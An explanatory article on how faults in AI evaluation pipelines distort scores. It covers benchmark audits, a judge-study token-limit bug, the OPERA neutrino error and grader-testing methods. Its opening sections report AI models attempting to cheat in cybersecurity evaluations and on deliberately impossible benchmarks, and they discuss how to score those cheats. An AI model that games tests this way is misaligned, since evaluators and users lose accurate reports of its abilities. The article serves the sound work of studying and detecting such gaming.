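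Attempts to cheat are more common than the CAISI figures suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published rates of attempted cheating in cybersecurity evaluations, which The Decoder reports as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Many attempts fail or get caught. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. The manual review is a reassuring sign of care, but reviewers could have missed a successful cheat without AISI knowing.

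It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat, and attributes the differences between models largely to training methods. But researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, in a study described on NIST's page, found that more capable models generally cheated more often. They built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so every pass was a false pass, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

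Evaluators who find cheating must still decide how to score it, and that choice can greatly change the result. METR measures an agent's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours from one set of runs, depending on how it scored cheating.

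A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks honestly. It then makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which eight succeed honestly, six succeed by cheating and six fail. With p as the success rate and t as the task length in hours, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂ t

At one hour, log₂ t is zero, so a = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20. The pass rate at 16 hours determines b, and the horizon is 2^(a/b).

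| Cheating runs count as | Pass rate at 16 hours | b | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.65 | 10 hours |
| Missing data | 8 of 14 (57%) | 0.48 | 24 hours |
| Successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.34 | 91 hours |

Six runs change the horizon ninefold. The two longer horizons lie beyond the longest task, where no results constrain the curve, so a small change in slope moves the crossing point far. METR's revised suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) puts the usual error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent models. The GPT-5.6 Sol estimates differ by a factor of more than 20.

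Counting a cheat as a failure is right for a claim about what the agent did. For a claim about the agent's ability, all three scoring rules rest on an assumption. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Dropping it assumes that the agent would have done about as well on those attempts as on the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck.

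### One audit, stage by stage

Most audits cover tasks or graders, but Berriche and colleagues examined every stage of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using ten models. They checked each benchmark for 15 kinds of fault and found 34 of the 120 possible instances. Every benchmark had at least two, and CTI-Bench had eight. The rejected requests and the perfect score from two answers in the previous section come from this study.

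At the dataset stage, to find wrong answers in the answer key, they listed 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with it. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these and confirmed 238 errors. In another 653, it found that the key was right and most models were wrong. Checking where most models disagree with the key is an easy way to find suspicious questions, but here it raised almost three false alarms for every real error.

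Faults at the later stages moved scores directly. The table gives the largest change for any model and, where several models were affected, the median:

| Stage | Fault or choice | Models affected | Largest effect (points) | Median effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A placeholder in the answer template confuses models | 4 of 10 | 90.9 | 81.3 |
| Inference | The paper and the released code use different sampling settings | 1 of 10 | 40 | – |
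| Extraction | Exact or looser matching of the answer | 8 of 10 | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Scoring | Unreadable answers drop out of the total | 9 of 10 | 85.4 | 55.9 |
| Aggregation | Scoring the probability of each choice or the written answer | 8 of 10 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Aggregation | Strict or lenient rules for naming an attacker | 10 of 10 | 70 | 33.5 |

An error's largest effect is a poor guide to its usual one. The matching rule moved one model, Primus-Merged, from 0.3% to 80.0%, but the median change was barely more than a point. A stop setting that cut off one model's answers lowered its score by 85.9 points, which was also far from the usual effect. An evaluator who tried such a pipeline on two or three models that the error barely affected could easily conclude that it worked. The 90.9 points for the placeholder are also less certain than they look, because they measure the distance from other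 models' scores, and the affected models might have scored lower anyway.

The difference in sampling settings moved the score by 40 points, a net change of 200 questions out of 500. In total, 274 answers switched between right and wrong, about 237 in one direction and 37 in the other.

Some of these faults, such as dropping unreadable answers, make models look better than they are. When Berriche and colleagues put those answers back and gave them the worst possible mark, the nine affected models lost a median of 55.9 points. The true inflation is probably smaller, because some of those answers may have been good.

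To see how the faults affected comparisons between models, they reran all ten through a standardised pipeline. Nine moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Spearman's ρ between the original and new rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other, ranged from 0.73 to −0.47 across benchmarks. The lowest value was on MMLU-CS, a short test of computer security knowledge, where all four models built for cybersecurity fell three to seven places. Someone relying on the original ranking could have paid for a specialised security model whose advantage doesn't appear in the second ranking.

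The second ranking can't be assumed correct either, because the standardised pipeline uses a language model as its judge and depends on choices about several debatable questions. Berriche and colleagues call it a diagnostic tool, not a correct evaluator. Since the two rankings disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't identify which. Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because public databases make its faults unusually easy to observe, so the numbers may not carry over to other fields.

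### Why these figures don't give an error rate

Many of the samples were chosen because something already looked wrong, so averaging these results would not give a reliable estimate of the share of benchmark tasks that are broken. OpenAI picked tasks that models kept failing, Berriche and colleagues checked answers that models disputed, and the CORE-Bench team started regrading after an outsider wrote to them. Audits that find nothing are probably also published less often, while faults in benchmarks that nobody audits go unrecorded.

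People check surprising results more than expected ones, and they tend to check failures rather than passes. The CORE-Bench team recommends manually reviewing the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark, because grading bugs are often the reason they are unsolved. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model. Both are good advice, but rechecking failures alone can only raise a score. In the first section's example of 100 tasks, ten false reds and ten false greens cancelled out to give a correct score of 50%. A reviewer who found all ten false reds but checked no passes would raise the score to 60%, making it less accurate than before the review.

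Software testing has a longer record, which also suggests that faulty tests mostly fail correct work. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code* (Vahabzadeh, Fard and Mesbah, 2015) collected 5,556 reports of faulty tests from 211 Apache Software Foundation projects and examined 443 of them closely. In the large majority of these, the test had failed although the program was correct, and only a small minority concerned tests that passed a faulty program. Similarly, nearly all of the 21 faults that the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers fixed would fail correct work. The clear exception is a task where leftover files let agents cheat.

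This may be because people can only report bugs they notice, which is a simpler explanation than test writers seldom making the kind of mistake that lets bad work through. A false alarm interrupts a programmer who knows the code is fine, but nothing alerts anyone to a test that wrongly passes. The ratio of false alarms to false passes among reported bugs is therefore weak evidence of the ratio among all bugs, and the same is true for evaluations of AI systems.

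Faults keep turning up in tasks that had already passed review. Nadgir and colleagues also built a companion to CORE-Bench with tasks from other scientific fields. After they removed or repaired the faulty tasks, 24 were left. They then ran 12 more agents, read the transcripts of the failures, and had to remove five more tasks. Some faults appear only when an agent takes an unusual approach, so the number found depends on which agents have tried the task.

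Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, catch a second batch and count how many carry a mark. If the two catches are independent, the total is about the first catch times the second, divided by the overlap. On Terminal-Bench 2, the maintainers caught 21 faults. Wang and colleagues' auditor caught 14 of the same ones, and reviewers confirmed another eight, which makes 22. The estimated total is

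21 × 22 ÷ 14 = 33

The two searches together found 29 distinct faults, so about four would have escaped both. But the searches aren't independent, because people and software both tend to find obvious faults and miss subtle ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes faults that neither search could detect.

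## Why can larger samples, replication and controlled experiments miss the error?

Researchers who doubt a result usually collect more data, repeat the experiment, or change one factor while holding the others fixed. These checks are good at exposing results that are due to chance. They can all miss a fault in the pipeline, because each may use the same faulty part and produce the same wrong answer. That agreement then makes the researcher more confident in the result.

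### A judge that seemed to struggle with Turkish

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when Ballı was studying the biases of LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Each item paired a correct answer with a "hallucinated" one that contradicted the source text, and the judge had to choose the faithful answer. The English items came from HaluEval, an existing benchmark. For the Turkish items, Ballı had the model DeepSeek write both answers about short encyclopedia passages.

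GLM, one of the three judges, scored 0.54 on the first 50 Turkish items, where guessing would give about 0.5. With 500 items it scored 0.64, compared with 0.96 in English. The other two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, scored 0.99 and 0.85 on the same Turkish items. This order matched the models' order on separate measures of Turkish.

Ballı then looked for a mechanism. GLM split Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other models did, so excessive splitting was not the cause. A better explanation was that GLM had perhaps trained on too little Turkish. According to the published reports on the GLM models, an earlier version had trained mainly on Chinese and English text.

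To test this, Ballı ran a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote the Turkish answers and the judge, GLM, and the task stayed the same. GLM scored 0.61 on 200 items written by DeepSeek and 1.00 on Gemini's. GLM could apparently judge Turkish, so Ballı concluded that something in DeepSeek's writing caused GLM in particular to fail, and planned to make this the paper's central finding.

A comparison of answer lengths then nearly revealed the fault. DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. But Ballı again had an explanation, reasoning that a very short answer gives a judge little information, so the judge with the weakest Turkish should be affected most.

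Ballı read the items only at this point, and found that none of DeepSeek's hallucinated answers was usable as a wrong answer. Of these answers, 81.0% began with a polite opening such as "Tabii ki" ("of course") and broke off. In 12.2%, DeepSeek repeated the correct answer word for word, so the judge was comparing identical answers. The remaining 6.8% were other fragments.

The code that asked DeepSeek to write answers and the code that asked the judges for verdicts shared a setting that limited every reply to five tokens. That is enough for "A" or "B" but not for a paragraph. Requests for Gemini to write answers went through separate code without this limit. Ballı gave the writing requests their own limit of 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to omit the polite openings. After that, 98.8% of the answers were usable, and GLM scored 1.00.

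| Writer of the answers | Token limit | GLM's score | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0.61 | 200 |
| Gemini | None set | 1.00 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 1.00 | 80 |

The controlled experiment, shown in the first two rows, changed the writer and the token limit together, so it could not show which mattered. The third row has the same writer as the first but a different token limit, and the gap disappears.

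The corrected sample is small, but it is large enough to rule out anything like the original gap. If GLM's true score were below about 0.96, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 80 items right. The result doesn't show that GLM judges Turkish as well as English, because a modest weakness would not show up on items this easy.

There is also some doubt about what the 0.64 measures. Ballı usually calls it accuracy, but the paper's method section defines a "selection" score as how often a judge makes the same choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. The paper reports GLM's accuracy on the faulty items as 0.642 in one place and 0.845 in another. Gemini's 0.99 makes more sense as consistency, because 12.2% of the pairs are identical and a judge going by content alone would pick the "correct" answer about 94% of the time at best. Both of GLM's scores rose to at least 0.99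 after the fix, so the gap was false on either reading, but its size is less certain than the paper suggests.

### An effect that changed size

The same fault distorted another result without creating it. To test for a bias towards formatting, Ballı showed each judge the same correct answer twice, once as plain text and once with a bullet point in front, and asked which was more faithful. The table gives the share of Turkish items on which each judge chose the bulleted version:

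| Judge | Answers of one or two words | Answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| GLM | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 0.02 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek slightly preferred plain text when the answers were short and strongly preferred bullets when they were long. A researcher with only the truncated answers would have reported the wrong direction for DeepSeek and too strong a preference for GLM. Ballı had also concluded that the preferences were much the same in both languages, but that comparison covered only very short answers, because the correct answers in HaluEval average 2.2 words, about the same as the truncated Turkish ones.

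Ballı treats these preferences as real but dependent on length. That is plausible, but the long answers came from Gemini and the short Turkish ones from DeepSeek, so the writer changed along with the length. The two versions also appeared in a fixed order. If the plain version always came first, a judge that always picked the first option would score zero, and Gemini's score was close to zero.

### Why more data doesn't help

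A reported score has three parts:

reported score = true score + bias + sampling error

Sampling error depends on which items happen to be in the test, so it varies between samples and tends to average out. Bias stays the same however many items the evaluator adds. If GLM's true score was 1.00, the five-token limit produced a bias of −0.36.

The usual 95% confidence interval for a score p on n items is

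p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

This formula covers sampling error only. For GLM's Turkish scores it gives:

| Items | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.40 to 0.68 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| 50,000 (hypothetical) | 0.64 | 0.636 to 0.644 |

A hundred times as many items would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still be centred on 0.64. The interval correctly estimates how GLM would score on an endless supply of truncated answers, which nobody meant to measure.

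The typical size of the total error is the square root of bias² + p(1 − p)/n. It is 0.3606 with 500 items and 0.3600 with 50,000, so the extra 49,500 items reduce the error by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Smaller biases are harder to notice, and here a larger sample can make the reported interval more misleading. Suppose the pipeline adds two percentage points to a score of about 0.64. The next table shows how often a 95% interval would contain the true score:

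| Items | Intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 94% |
| 500 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 16% |
| 50,000 | Almost none |

With 50 items, the interval is wide enough to include the truth despite the bias. With 50,000, it is narrow and almost certainly wrong.

### Total evaluation error

A pipeline can have this problem without containing a bug. The wording of a prompt or the choice of judge may push scores up or down, and an evaluator who uses one prompt and one judge gets the same push in every sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a framework called "total evaluation error" for estimating how much each of these choices contributes. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

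σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M + …

for N items, V versions of the prompt and M judges. The remaining terms cover combinations, such as a judge that is unusually harsh on certain items. Adding items shrinks the first term towards zero. With one prompt and one judge, the next two terms stay at full size.

The usual ("naive") standard error leaves those terms out. In Messing's tests on ratings of safety and political ideology, it was 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected one, so the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times the naive figure. In the safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, most of the variance came from the questions. An evaluator can't assume that the largest source of error is the same on every benchmark.

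Messing also showed coverage falling as the sample grows. Three judge models, using five prompts each, scored 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt as the true value. In simulations, an evaluator who used only one combination got nominal 95% intervals that contained this value reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Coverage for the corrected intervals stayed at or above 95%.

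The public ranking for Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives intervals that reflect only repeated runs on the same tasks. According to those intervals, four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other differ. When Messing included the uncertainty from the choice of scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

The framework measures how much a score varies when the evaluator changes the pipeline, so it can't measure an error that every version shares. If Ballı had tried ten more judges and five more prompts on the truncated answers, the interval would have been wider, but the judges would still have been choosing between fragments. Messing says that the framework deals with reliability, and that deciding whether a judge is correct takes outside evidence.

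Varying the pipeline does help when only some versions contain the fault. One of Messing's MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran past the length limit. Messing excluded that prompt, but scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%, and anyone looking at the breakdown would have known to check the prompts.

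### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Physicists went through a similar sequence in 2011. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of neutrinos (particles that pass easily through rock) to detectors under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 km away. One of these detectors, OPERA, recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos, which seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

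CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* contains the original September 2011 announcement and later updates. Before the announcement, the OPERA team spent months on cross-checks without finding an error. It then asked other physicists to look for one.

One suspected source of error was the beam. CERN had produced the neutrinos from proton pulses 10.5 microseconds long. Nobody could tell which part of a pulse a given neutrino came from, so the team had to estimate the travel time by fitting the pattern of arrivals to the shape of the pulses. In October and November, CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, which let the team match each neutrino to its pulse. Measurements of twenty neutrinos showed the same early arrival. CERN correctly reported that the test had ruled out one potential source of error and had not changed the initial conclusion.

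The error came from a connector that was not properly attached to OPERA's underground clock. It was on the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) explains in its corrected version that less light reached the clock, so the circuit there took about 73 nanoseconds longer to register each signal. This made the clock run late, so it recorded every neutrino as arriving too early.

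The team measured the fibre's delay in 2006, and again with a different method in 2007. The two measurements agreed because both were right. The connection became faulty in 2008, after the team had finished checking it.

A second fault worked in the other direction. The clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which made some arrival times up to 74 nanoseconds too late. Correcting only the fibre would have made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 15 nanoseconds after light. With both corrections, the neutrinos in the main data averaged 6.5 nanoseconds ahead of light, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, so there was no sign of a real difference. The 20 neutrinos from the short pulses, which had seemed to confirm the discovery, now averaged 1.9 nanoseconds behind light, with a statistical error of 3.7.

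Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, reported one of two other checks that did not depend on the faulty connection in the same way. They timed neutrinos from the same short pulses with another detector at Gran Sasso. They used the same GPS receivers as OPERA but measured the delay of their own underground link in December 2011. The average arrival time of their seven neutrinos was within 0.3 nanoseconds of the expected time, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0 nanoseconds.

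The other check used muons from cosmic rays, which had nothing to do with CERN. These muons sometimes cross the mountain almost horizontally and pass through OPERA and then through a detector called LVD, about 160 metres away. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 of these muons in data from 2007 to 2012 and compared the times the two detectors recorded. Between August 2008 and December 2011, OPERA's timing differed by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds from its timing before and after that period.

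| Check | Was the bad connection involved? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 15,000 neutrinos | Yes | About 60 ns early |
| Short pulses, 20 neutrinos | Yes | Still early |
| Neutrinos by day against neutrinos by night | Yes, equally on both sides | No clear difference |
| ICARUS, 7 neutrinos | No | No early arrival |
| OPERA against LVD, 306 muons | Yes, on one side only | A shift of 73 ns |

The OPERA paper compares day and night measurements to test for hidden disturbances, such as changes in temperature. A constant delay cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other, so the fault would not have changed the result of the comparison.

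The muon comparison could also miss an error that stayed constant. Light takes about 530 nanoseconds to travel the 160 metres between the two detectors, but the average time difference was 616 nanoseconds. Agafonova and colleagues attributed the excess to a stable error and looked only for changes over time. If the connector had been loose for the whole period, the muon times would have shown no shift.

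### What a check has to depend on

Both cases support the rule that a check can expose a fault only if the fault would change that check's outcome. This matters more than the number of checks or the size of the samples. Seven neutrinos timed over a different link were more useful for detecting the timing fault than 15,000 timed over the faulty link.

A short calculation shows what a repeat through the same pipeline can and cannot do. Suppose a researcher finds a gap between two languages and starts with a 50% probability that it is due to chance, 40% that it is real and 10% that it comes from a fault. The researcher draws new items, runs them through the same pipeline and finds the gap again. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

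| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of finding the gap again | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Real gap | 40% | 95% | 76% |
| Fault in the pipeline | 10% | 95% | 19% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The repeat has almost eliminated chance as an explanation. A real gap is still exactly four times as probable as a fault, because both predicted the same outcome, and the probability of a fault has nearly doubled.

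The fault caused the difference between 0.61 and 1.00 in Ballı's controlled experiment, but a real weakness in judging DeepSeek's prose would have produced the same two numbers. Applying the rule therefore means comparing what the researcher would find if the fault were present with what they would find if the claimed effect were real. Running both writers through the same code with the same generous limit would have given different results in the two cases.

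Even with random assignment, a controlled experiment can detect a real effect and still mislead researchers about its cause. The forum post *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* describes a startup that tested versions of its sign-up pages on different visitors. Changing the order of two screens changed how many people clicked through, and the team concluded that users cared more about one screen's content. The author later found that a slow server was driving most of the clicks, and that the new order had merely hidden the delay. The post says its figures are invented, so it is an anecdote about this kind of mistake and doesn't show how common the mistake is.

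The post's advice is to measure many different things, in the hope that one will reveal what is going on. One reader objected that with enough variables, some will be correlated by chance. A revealing measurement can also be misinterpreted. In Ballı's case, the length comparison had already found two-word answers where there should have been dozens of words, but the finding was taken as support for the wrong theory.

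That comparison also shows that an aggregate statistic, the average length of the answers, reflected the fault, though Ballı misinterpreted it. Ballı's claim that only reading exposed the fault, and that no aggregate statistic did, is therefore too strong. Checks that looked only at the judges' choices could not have detected it. Ballı now recommends reporting average length and reading 15 to 20 items per condition.

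### When replication does help

Repeating an evaluation with the same code is useful when chance could plausibly explain the result. GLM's first score of 0.54 came from 50 items, too few for a stable score, so it needed more data before anyone tried to explain it. Repeating the evaluation can also expose intermittent faults, such as a server that fails on some days, because they change the result between runs.

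A replication can avoid a constant fault only by replacing the part that contains it. Ballı released a log of about 17,800 model calls, from which anyone can regenerate every number in the paper. Others can read the faulty answers in the log, but rerunning the original analysis on those calls will always return the same 0.64. A second team that wrote its own code for generating Turkish answers would have had to choose its own token limit, and would probably have noticed if the answers stopped after two words.

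Since nobody knows in advance which part is faulty, the best replication replaces as much of the original setup as possible. Two evaluations from different organisations can still use the same dataset, answer-extraction code and judge. CERN described ICARUS as having independent timing, and its timing was independent of the bad connector. But ICARUS shared the GPS link with OPERA, so it could have repeated an error in that link without anyone noticing.

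A replication also has to be precise enough to distinguish between the explanations. According to Antonello and colleagues, an earlier experiment, MINOS, had measured neutrinos travelling 51 ± 29 parts per million faster than light. OPERA's original figure was about 24 parts per million. MINOS used different equipment, but its result could not help decide between OPERA's claim and ordinary light speed because it was compatible with both.

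When a good replication disagrees with the original, someone still has to find out which is wrong. In March 2012, after the ICARUS result, CERN's research director said only that the evidence was "beginning to point towards" an error in OPERA's measurement. The case became much stronger once physicists had found that reconnecting the fibre returned its delay to the 2006 value and had used muon data to date the fault. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso had measured neutrino speeds consistent with that of light.

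Few evaluations of AI systems will get as much attention as OPERA's result, which contradicted a law of physics and so gave rival teams good reason to test it with their own instruments. It is unsurprising that a language model would judge Turkish less well than English, so if Ballı had not read the items, the false result might well have been published with a confidence interval, a replication and a controlled experiment to support it.

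## How can an evaluator be tested, and what does passing the test show?

To test a grader, someone gives it an answer and checks its verdict. The tester must already know the right verdict, but graders usually exist because working out verdicts by hand is slow. Software engineers call a way of checking whether a program's output is correct an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the test oracle problem. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called programs "non-testable" if they have no oracle or if their oracle is too hard to use in practice, such as a program that computes a number nobody has computed before.

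Testers rely on partial oracles, which can settle only some cases. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics that help people decide but sometimes mislead them. Every method for testing an evaluator depends on a partial oracle, and the choice of oracle determines which faults the method can find.

### Cases with known answers

The simplest method is to run controls. For an agent benchmark, the two cheapest are the reference solution, which must pass, and an empty attempt, which must fail. The delivery task needs a few more:

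| Answer given to the grader | Right verdict | A fault that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 96.12, from the reference script | Pass | The grader's file is missing |
| "The mean comes to 96.12 minutes" | Pass | The grader compares text character by character |
| Nothing | Fail | The grader returns a pass by default |
| 91.75, the mean for February | Fail | The grader allows an error of 5% |

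An evaluator should submit these through the harness, as an agent would, rather than straight to the grader, so that the reference solution also exposes a missing library or an impossible time limit. The reference solution would not have caught the token limit that gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3% on SecEval, because a stored solution never passes through the model's server. A question so easy that any working model gets it right can serve as a control for that stage.

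An empty attempt would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

The reference solution is a weaker control than it seems, because its author knows things that the task text may leave out. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The instructions told the agent to use `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Checking that the reference solution passes would not have revealed the mismatch, but an agent that followed the instructions would have analysed the wrong data. Reviewers missed the mismatch in several rounds of review. Tu and colleagues attribute such cases to "solution fixation", in which people who have solved a problem one way stop noticing the choices they made.

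A better control is to have a competent person attempt the task after seeing only its text. This takes far more work than rerunning a stored script, which is presumably why benchmarks rely on the script.

### Controls that the analysts don't recognise

An evaluation also depends on people, who read transcripts, discard runs that look broken and decide whether to believe the score. An announced control doesn't test their judgment, because they know what they are supposed to find.

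LIGO, the American observatory for gravitational waves, tested its analysts in September 2010. A small team secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the signal of two very dense objects, such as black holes, spiralling into each other. The other scientists knew such a "blind injection" was possible, but not whether one had happened. They found the signal, spent about six months checking it and drafted a paper announcing it. In March 2011, they opened an envelope and learned the signal was fake.

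This tested the detectors, the software and the scientists' judgement together. Because there was only one fake signal, the test couldn't measure how often they would miss one. It also couldn't measure how often they would mistake noise for a signal. The team designed the fake signal using accepted theory, and the search software relied on the same theory, so a mistake in the theory would have affected both.

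Evaluators of AI systems could copy the idea with little effort. At AISI, for example, someone could slip ten transcripts with known cheats into the manual reviewers' queue and count how many they report.

### Planted faults

An evaluator can write only so many wrong answers by hand. Mutation testing produces them automatically. A tool takes a working program, makes one small change to produce a "mutant", and runs the tests on it. The tests should fail the mutant. For a benchmark of coding tasks, the starting point is the reference solution:

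| Change to the delivery script | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reads February instead of March | 91.75 | Fail |
| Takes the median instead of the mean | 93.50 | Fail |
| Leaves out 31 March | 96.12 | Pass |

The last mutant survives because, in this invented data, nobody delivered anything on 31 March. The grader therefore can't distinguish a correct script from one that drops the last day of the month. An evaluator who wants to catch that mistake can add a 31 March delivery to the data.

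Some mutants survive for a harmless reason. For example, replacing a + b with b + a changes the program's text but never its output, so the tests should still pass. Someone has to inspect the surviving mutants to find out which ones reveal a gap in the tests.

Mutation testing measures how well a grader rejects slightly wrong work. It doesn't measure whether the grader accepts correct work that looks different from the reference solution, and many of the false failures in published audits came from such work.

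Evaluators can also plant faults in the pipeline itself, for example by shortening a token limit or shuffling an answer key, and see whether anyone notices. A technique called error seeding turns the result into an estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose a team plants 50 faults. Reviewers who don't know where they are find 47 of them, along with 12 natural faults that nobody planted. The reviewers found 94% of the planted faults. If they also found 94% of the natural ones, the total number of natural faults is

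12 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 12.8

which leaves about 0.8 still hidden. This is the fish calculation from the audit of Terminal-Bench 2, with planted faults as the marked fish. The 0.8 is only an average. If there were 13 natural faults, reviewers this good would still miss at least one of them more than half the time.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones:

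| Chance of finding a natural fault, relative to a planted one | Share of natural faults found | Estimated total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 94% | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Four fifths | 75% | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Half | 47% | 25.5 | 13.5 |
| One tenth | 9% | 127.7 | 115.7 |

The reviewers' results, 47 and 12, are the same in every row, so we can't tell from them which row is right. There is good reason to doubt the top row, because the people who wrote the code have already missed the natural faults, whereas someone had to think of each planted one. A planted fault also tends to sit in one place, but the leaderboard faults that Liu found arose from interactions between components that were each sensible on their own.

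Researchers who test fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software to find bugs, have the same worry. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), the report of a contest between fuzzers, warns that performance on artificial bugs may not reflect performance on real ones, and that real bugs are hard to collect. The results also give a reason not to rely on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test runs, because a fuzzer called AFL found more bugs than its relative AFL++ while covering less code. Similarly, a test suite can run every line of a grader without checking whether any of its verdicts are correct.

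One compromise is to plant faults that people have already found and fixed, much like the repaired Terminal-Bench 2 faults used to test an automated auditor. These faults are realistic, but they include only ones that someone was able to notice.

### Relations between answers

Metamorphic testing can find errors in a program even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. The tester changes the input in a known way, then compares the new output with the old one to check that it changed only as it should. For example, shuffling delivery records should leave the mean delivery time the same, and converting the times from minutes to seconds should multiply it by 60.

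For a grader, one such relation is that adding a unit to an answer shouldn't change the verdict. The text comparison that marked "96.12 minutes" wrong violates this relation, and a tester could discover the violation without knowing that 96.12 is correct.

A grader that passes every answer also satisfies the same relation. To catch it, the tester needs a relation that requires the verdict to change. For example, if an answer passes, that answer plus ten must fail. Both relations together would still miss a wrong stored value. A grader that stored 69.12 by mistake would handle units correctly and reject 79.12, but it would fail every agent that got the task right.

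Ballı applied this reasoning to the construction of test items, after the truncated Turkish answers had produced a false result. If a script makes the wrong answer in each pair by altering the right one, a program can check the alteration, whereas a wrong answer written by a language model has no fixed relation to the right one. To demonstrate this, Ballı wrote a script to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but deliberately gave it a 30% chance of skipping each sentence. It skipped 20, leaving their "wrong" versions identical to the originals. A string comparison of the two versions correctly classified all 50 items as changed or unchanged, with no model calls or human reading.

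The perfect score was guaranteed because the planted fault left the string unchanged, and the check tested whether the string had changed. The experiment shows that this way of building items makes one kind of fault trivial to detect, but not how well the check would detect others. For example, changing "at least 3" to "at least 2" alters the string, so the check would accept the new sentence as a wrong answer even though it is still true. Ballı acknowledges that the experiment covers one type of fault in one set of items, and that answers built by rule can be unnatural.

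The two designs also differ less than Ballı suggests. In the original faulty data, about one in eight of the supposedly wrong answers was a word-for-word copy of the right one. The same string comparison would have flagged those copies, even though a language model had written them. It couldn't have identified the other bad answers, but dozens of identical pairs would have been reason enough to inspect the data.

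### Tests for model judges

When the grader is a language model, nobody can read its rules, so testers edit the answers and see whether its verdicts change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates such edits. Some edits, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing, should not change the verdict. Others, such as rewriting an acceptable answer so that it breaks the rules, should reverse it.

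Their test on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, gives both kinds of error. Models edited 16 transcripts to violate the grading rubric and 16 to satisfy it, and four judges graded the results:

| Judge | Violations missed | Satisfactory transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
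| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

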